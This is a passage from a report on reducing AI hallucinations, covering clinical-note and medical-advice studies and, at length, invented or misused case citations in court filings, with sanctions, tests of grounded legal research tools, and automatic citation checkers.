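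Monitoring would show how often this happens in practice, but Agweyu and colleagues doubt that developers and clinics will do it unless regulators require it. Some hospitals monitor voluntarily on a small scale. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them (about one in 21) for errors.

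### Which strategy did the work

Prevention produced the clearest reductions in errors, while the results for detection and disclosure depended on what doctors did with them.

| Study | What helped | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues, clinical notes | Prevention, through better instructions | Some omissions and a few hallucinations |
| Wu and colleagues, advice on 100 cases | Probably grounding, since tools that search medical sources made the fewest severe errors | Omissions, and good advice that doctors left out |
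| Agweyu and colleagues, randomized trial | Detection of clinicians' errors by the model | Poor responses to alerts, and no clear change in treatment failure |
| Traffic-light trial | Detection by other models, with disclosure to the doctor | Unknown, as the trial reported only average scores |
| Spitzer and colleagues, radiology | Disclosure of the model's reasoning | About 30% agreement with wrong diagnoses |
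| *Calm-Whisper* and Aparin and colleagues | Prevention, through changes to the model or its internal activity | Some inventions, and every unrepaired copy |

Only the Kenyan trial measured what happened to patients afterwards. In that trial, better notes and mostly sound alerts did not measurably reduce treatment failures, which is a reason for caution about the other studies.

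## Evidence from legal work

Invented cases have kept reaching courts since 2023, although legal citations should be among the easiest claims to check. A citation such as "15 F.3d 1338" gives a volume, a series of law reports and a page, so anyone with a good database can usually find out within minutes whether the case exists. Unlike checking a diagnosis, this takes no expert reasoning.

### From *Mata v. Avianca* to 2,334 cases

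In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers relied on a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, according to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such incidents. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the two stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel punished the lawyers and their firm for persisting as well as for the original mistake. He fined them $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

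The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would keep other lawyers from doing the same, but he later called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025). Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for courts. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use remained unconfirmed. It omits fakes that nobody noticed, and some entries record only a warning.

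The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported a total of 129 cases in May 2025. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, a Bloomberg Government article, put the total at about 712 by late 2025. It had reached 1,455 by 17 May 2026, and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, puts it at 2,334 on 23 November.

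The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth as of 23 November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, which would make the decline a success for prevention. He also thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, and at least 33 must date from before October, because the fourth quarter has only 117. But lawyers' use of AI was still growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the decline is real, the error rate per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen faster than the number of cases.

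### Who makes the errors and who finds them

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in the database on 12 October 2026. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by that date.

Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. About 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices. Small firms make up much of the profession, so this doesn't prove that they are more careless, but they also have fewer people to check a brief. Of the 34 cases that named a tool, 18 involved ChatGPT. Some involved products sold specifically to lawyers, including those of Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two dominant legal research services.

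People whose job includes checking others have made the same mistake. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes an American judge whose law clerk used the AI search tool Perplexity to draft an order. The judge's office normally checks citations with software, but it published this draft without doing so. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case that apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counted 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by late October.

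The database has no column for who found the error. Bloomberg Government reports that opposing lawyers often find these errors and judges sometimes do. In a New York foreclosure case described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the opposing lawyer found six invented cases. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal court in Delaware found the fake citations itself and fined two lawyers.

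The database doesn't include errors that people caught before filing, so it can't show how well checking works. One Colorado lawyer, Zachariah Crabill, found his errors before a hearing, but he didn't tell the court and falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days.

### Sanctions and bad corrections

The largest sum that Vaquill found for an American case involving a lawyer is $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon. Such sums can include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. Only 158 of the 587 lawyer entries record a payment of more than a dollar, and the median among those is $3,000. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay a professional regulator $31,150 in costs. An expert told Law Times that this was the country's highest such award (*Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*,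 2026).

Other penalties can be more serious than a fine. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* from practising before it for six months. A New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. But judges don't always agree on penalties. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which one judge wanted sanctions for "an astonishing number" of bad citations, while the majority only reminded the lawyer to be careful.

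Several of these cases also involved a correction that left the error in place. In *Couvrette*, the invented cases were removed from the brief but the statements of law they had been cited to support remained, which the court called a coverup. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware ruling of November 2026. After learning that quotations in his brief didn't exist, a lawyer removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired the AI subcommittee of his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Masnick (2026) reports on lawyers whose corrected brief contained further invented cases.

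### Tools that answer from real cases

Legal research companies promised to solve the problem with grounded tools, which answer from a collection of real cases and link to them. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three such products in spring 2024 with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly in advance so that they couldn't select only those that made the tools look bad.

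Of these questions, 80 concerned general legal research, 70 had answers that depended on place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. Legal experts graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source.

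| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without searching documents. The last column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% only because it gave so few complete answers. It searches guides written by the company's lawyers instead of cases.

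Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI, objected to the study on two grounds. One was that an early version had tested the wrong product, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). LawNext later explained that the researchers had asked for access to the Westlaw tool and the company had refused. The company then granted access, and the Westlaw tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

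The other, stronger objection is that the study included types of question that Thomson Reuters said it rarely or never received. The company said that its own tests on customers' typical questions showed about 90% accuracy. Magesh and colleagues agree that they chose hard questions and did not estimate the error rate in everyday use. However, Thomson Reuters gave no data that outsiders could check, and even 90% accuracy would mean that one answer in ten was inaccurate.

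LexisNexis replied that it promises real linked citations, not perfect answers, and that it had already released a better version. The figures are more than two years old and are weak evidence about current products, but the same type of error has persisted. In a 2026 case, *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the court warned that tools from trusted providers still carry a risk. Hicks describes a 2026 test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had since set aside, or conceded points that the client didn't need to give up.

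### Invented cases and misused cases

A checker can expose an invented case by searching for the citation. If the case is real but doesn't support the claim, the search will find it, so someone has to read the case to catch the error. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases for this reason.

Reading the case takes legal knowledge as well as time. A judgment includes the arguments that the court rejected, so a sentence in it may be the opposite of what the court decided. The Westlaw tool stated that a court had recognised users' rights to their creations in the online game Second Life, but the passage it relied on described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. In another answer, it stated that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a ruling by the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can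 do. Checkers also have to know whether a later case has overruled the one cited, which they can't learn from the cited case itself.

Detecting some misuse of a case requires reading the entire decision. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) presents a test set of 3,396 claims about court decisions. A quarter of them concern details or arguments that the decision never mentions, so no single passage contradicts them. Careful readers may also disagree about whether a case supports an argument. When an additional expert regraded 48 of the answers in the study by Magesh and colleagues, the new grades matched the original ones 85% of the time.

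### Whether models still invent cases

The evidence that newer models invent fewer cases is mixed. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or the name belonged to a different case. The hallucination rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

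If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one of these errors at the lowest rate and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's rate. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem will not correct itself as models improve. Charlotin's figures for 2026, which show a decline in court cases, are evidence against this. But the two findings are compatible, because the newest model in the experiment dates from late 2025, before the decline. Repeating the 92 requests on current models would show whether newer models explain it.

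### Four remedies

Courts, companies and researchers have proposed several remedies, which act at different points.

| Remedy | What it does | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that cite only from a database | Prevents most invented cases | Fewer hallucinations than GPT-4 in 2024, but many misused cases |
| Automatic citation checks | Detect errors, before filing if someone runs them | Good results on invented cases in tests, but no measured effect on courts |
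| Duties to verify or certify | Deter carelessness and make people look for errors | No visible fall in cases after courts and bar associations introduced them |
| Sanctions | Deter, and encourage prompt correction | Cases grew for years despite them |

A tool that can only link to stored documents can't link to an invented case, although the model may still write an unlinked citation from memory. Magesh and colleagues mention a report that in 2024 Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025. The larger weakness is that a working link makes a case look reliable even when the tool misuses it.

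Automatic checks have the best test results. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from real appeal briefs written before 2022, inserted errors into half of them and added 300 AI-written summaries of cases. GPT-5, which could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, found 84.4% of the errors. In an earlier run, it caught every invented case and 97% of the mismatched names. But only 41% of its flags were correct. Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of its flags were correct.

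GPT-5 also found 83% of the claims that misrepresented a real case. That figure probably overstates how well it would do on a real brief, because 258 of the 300 AI-written summaries were false, and a checker that flagged all 300 would have caught every error.

Some false alarms came from gaps in the free database. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener lookups didn't find, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them. Searching for a case's name can also make an invented case look real. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that Castel named the invented cases in his *Mata* order and attached a copy of one. A search for that case's name can therefore lead to a genuine court document.

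People often don't check AI output at all, and certification rules try to address this. By May 2024 more than 25 American federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, and the American Bar Association issued a formal warning that July. The number of American cases involving lawyers then rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. The rules may have helped, because AI use was also growing, but only a comparison of similar courts with and without them could show this.

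Lawyers who sign a filing are already responsible for its contents, so a certificate is mostly a reminder. Pfefferkorn expects some to sign it and file invented cases anyway. Even so, UNC Law Library reports that one American state changed its rules in 2026 to require filings to include verification that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule and decided against it. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions another proposal, which would require people to attach copies of unpublished cases. The lawyers in *Mata* submitted copies too, so copies help only if the court can verify their source.

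Sanctions have a poor record as a deterrent. Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case, including one who appeared in four within 30 days. Sanctions may work better as an incentive to correct errors honestly. In both *Lnu* and *Fletcher v. Experian*, the courts wrote that the lawyers might have received lighter penalties if they had been open about what happened. Making the offender pay the other side's costs also rewards the people who find the errors.

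Professional penalties don't reach people who represent themselves, who make up most of the American cases and often don't know that AI can invent a citation. Free access to case law would help them but isn't enough, since Canadian lawyers still file invented cases even though a free database covers all of Canada's courts. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu et al.) suggests that courts screen documents automatically at or before filing. Screening would not depend on the author suspecting an error, but a person would still have to review the flagged citations so that courts don't reject citations to real cases missing from the database.
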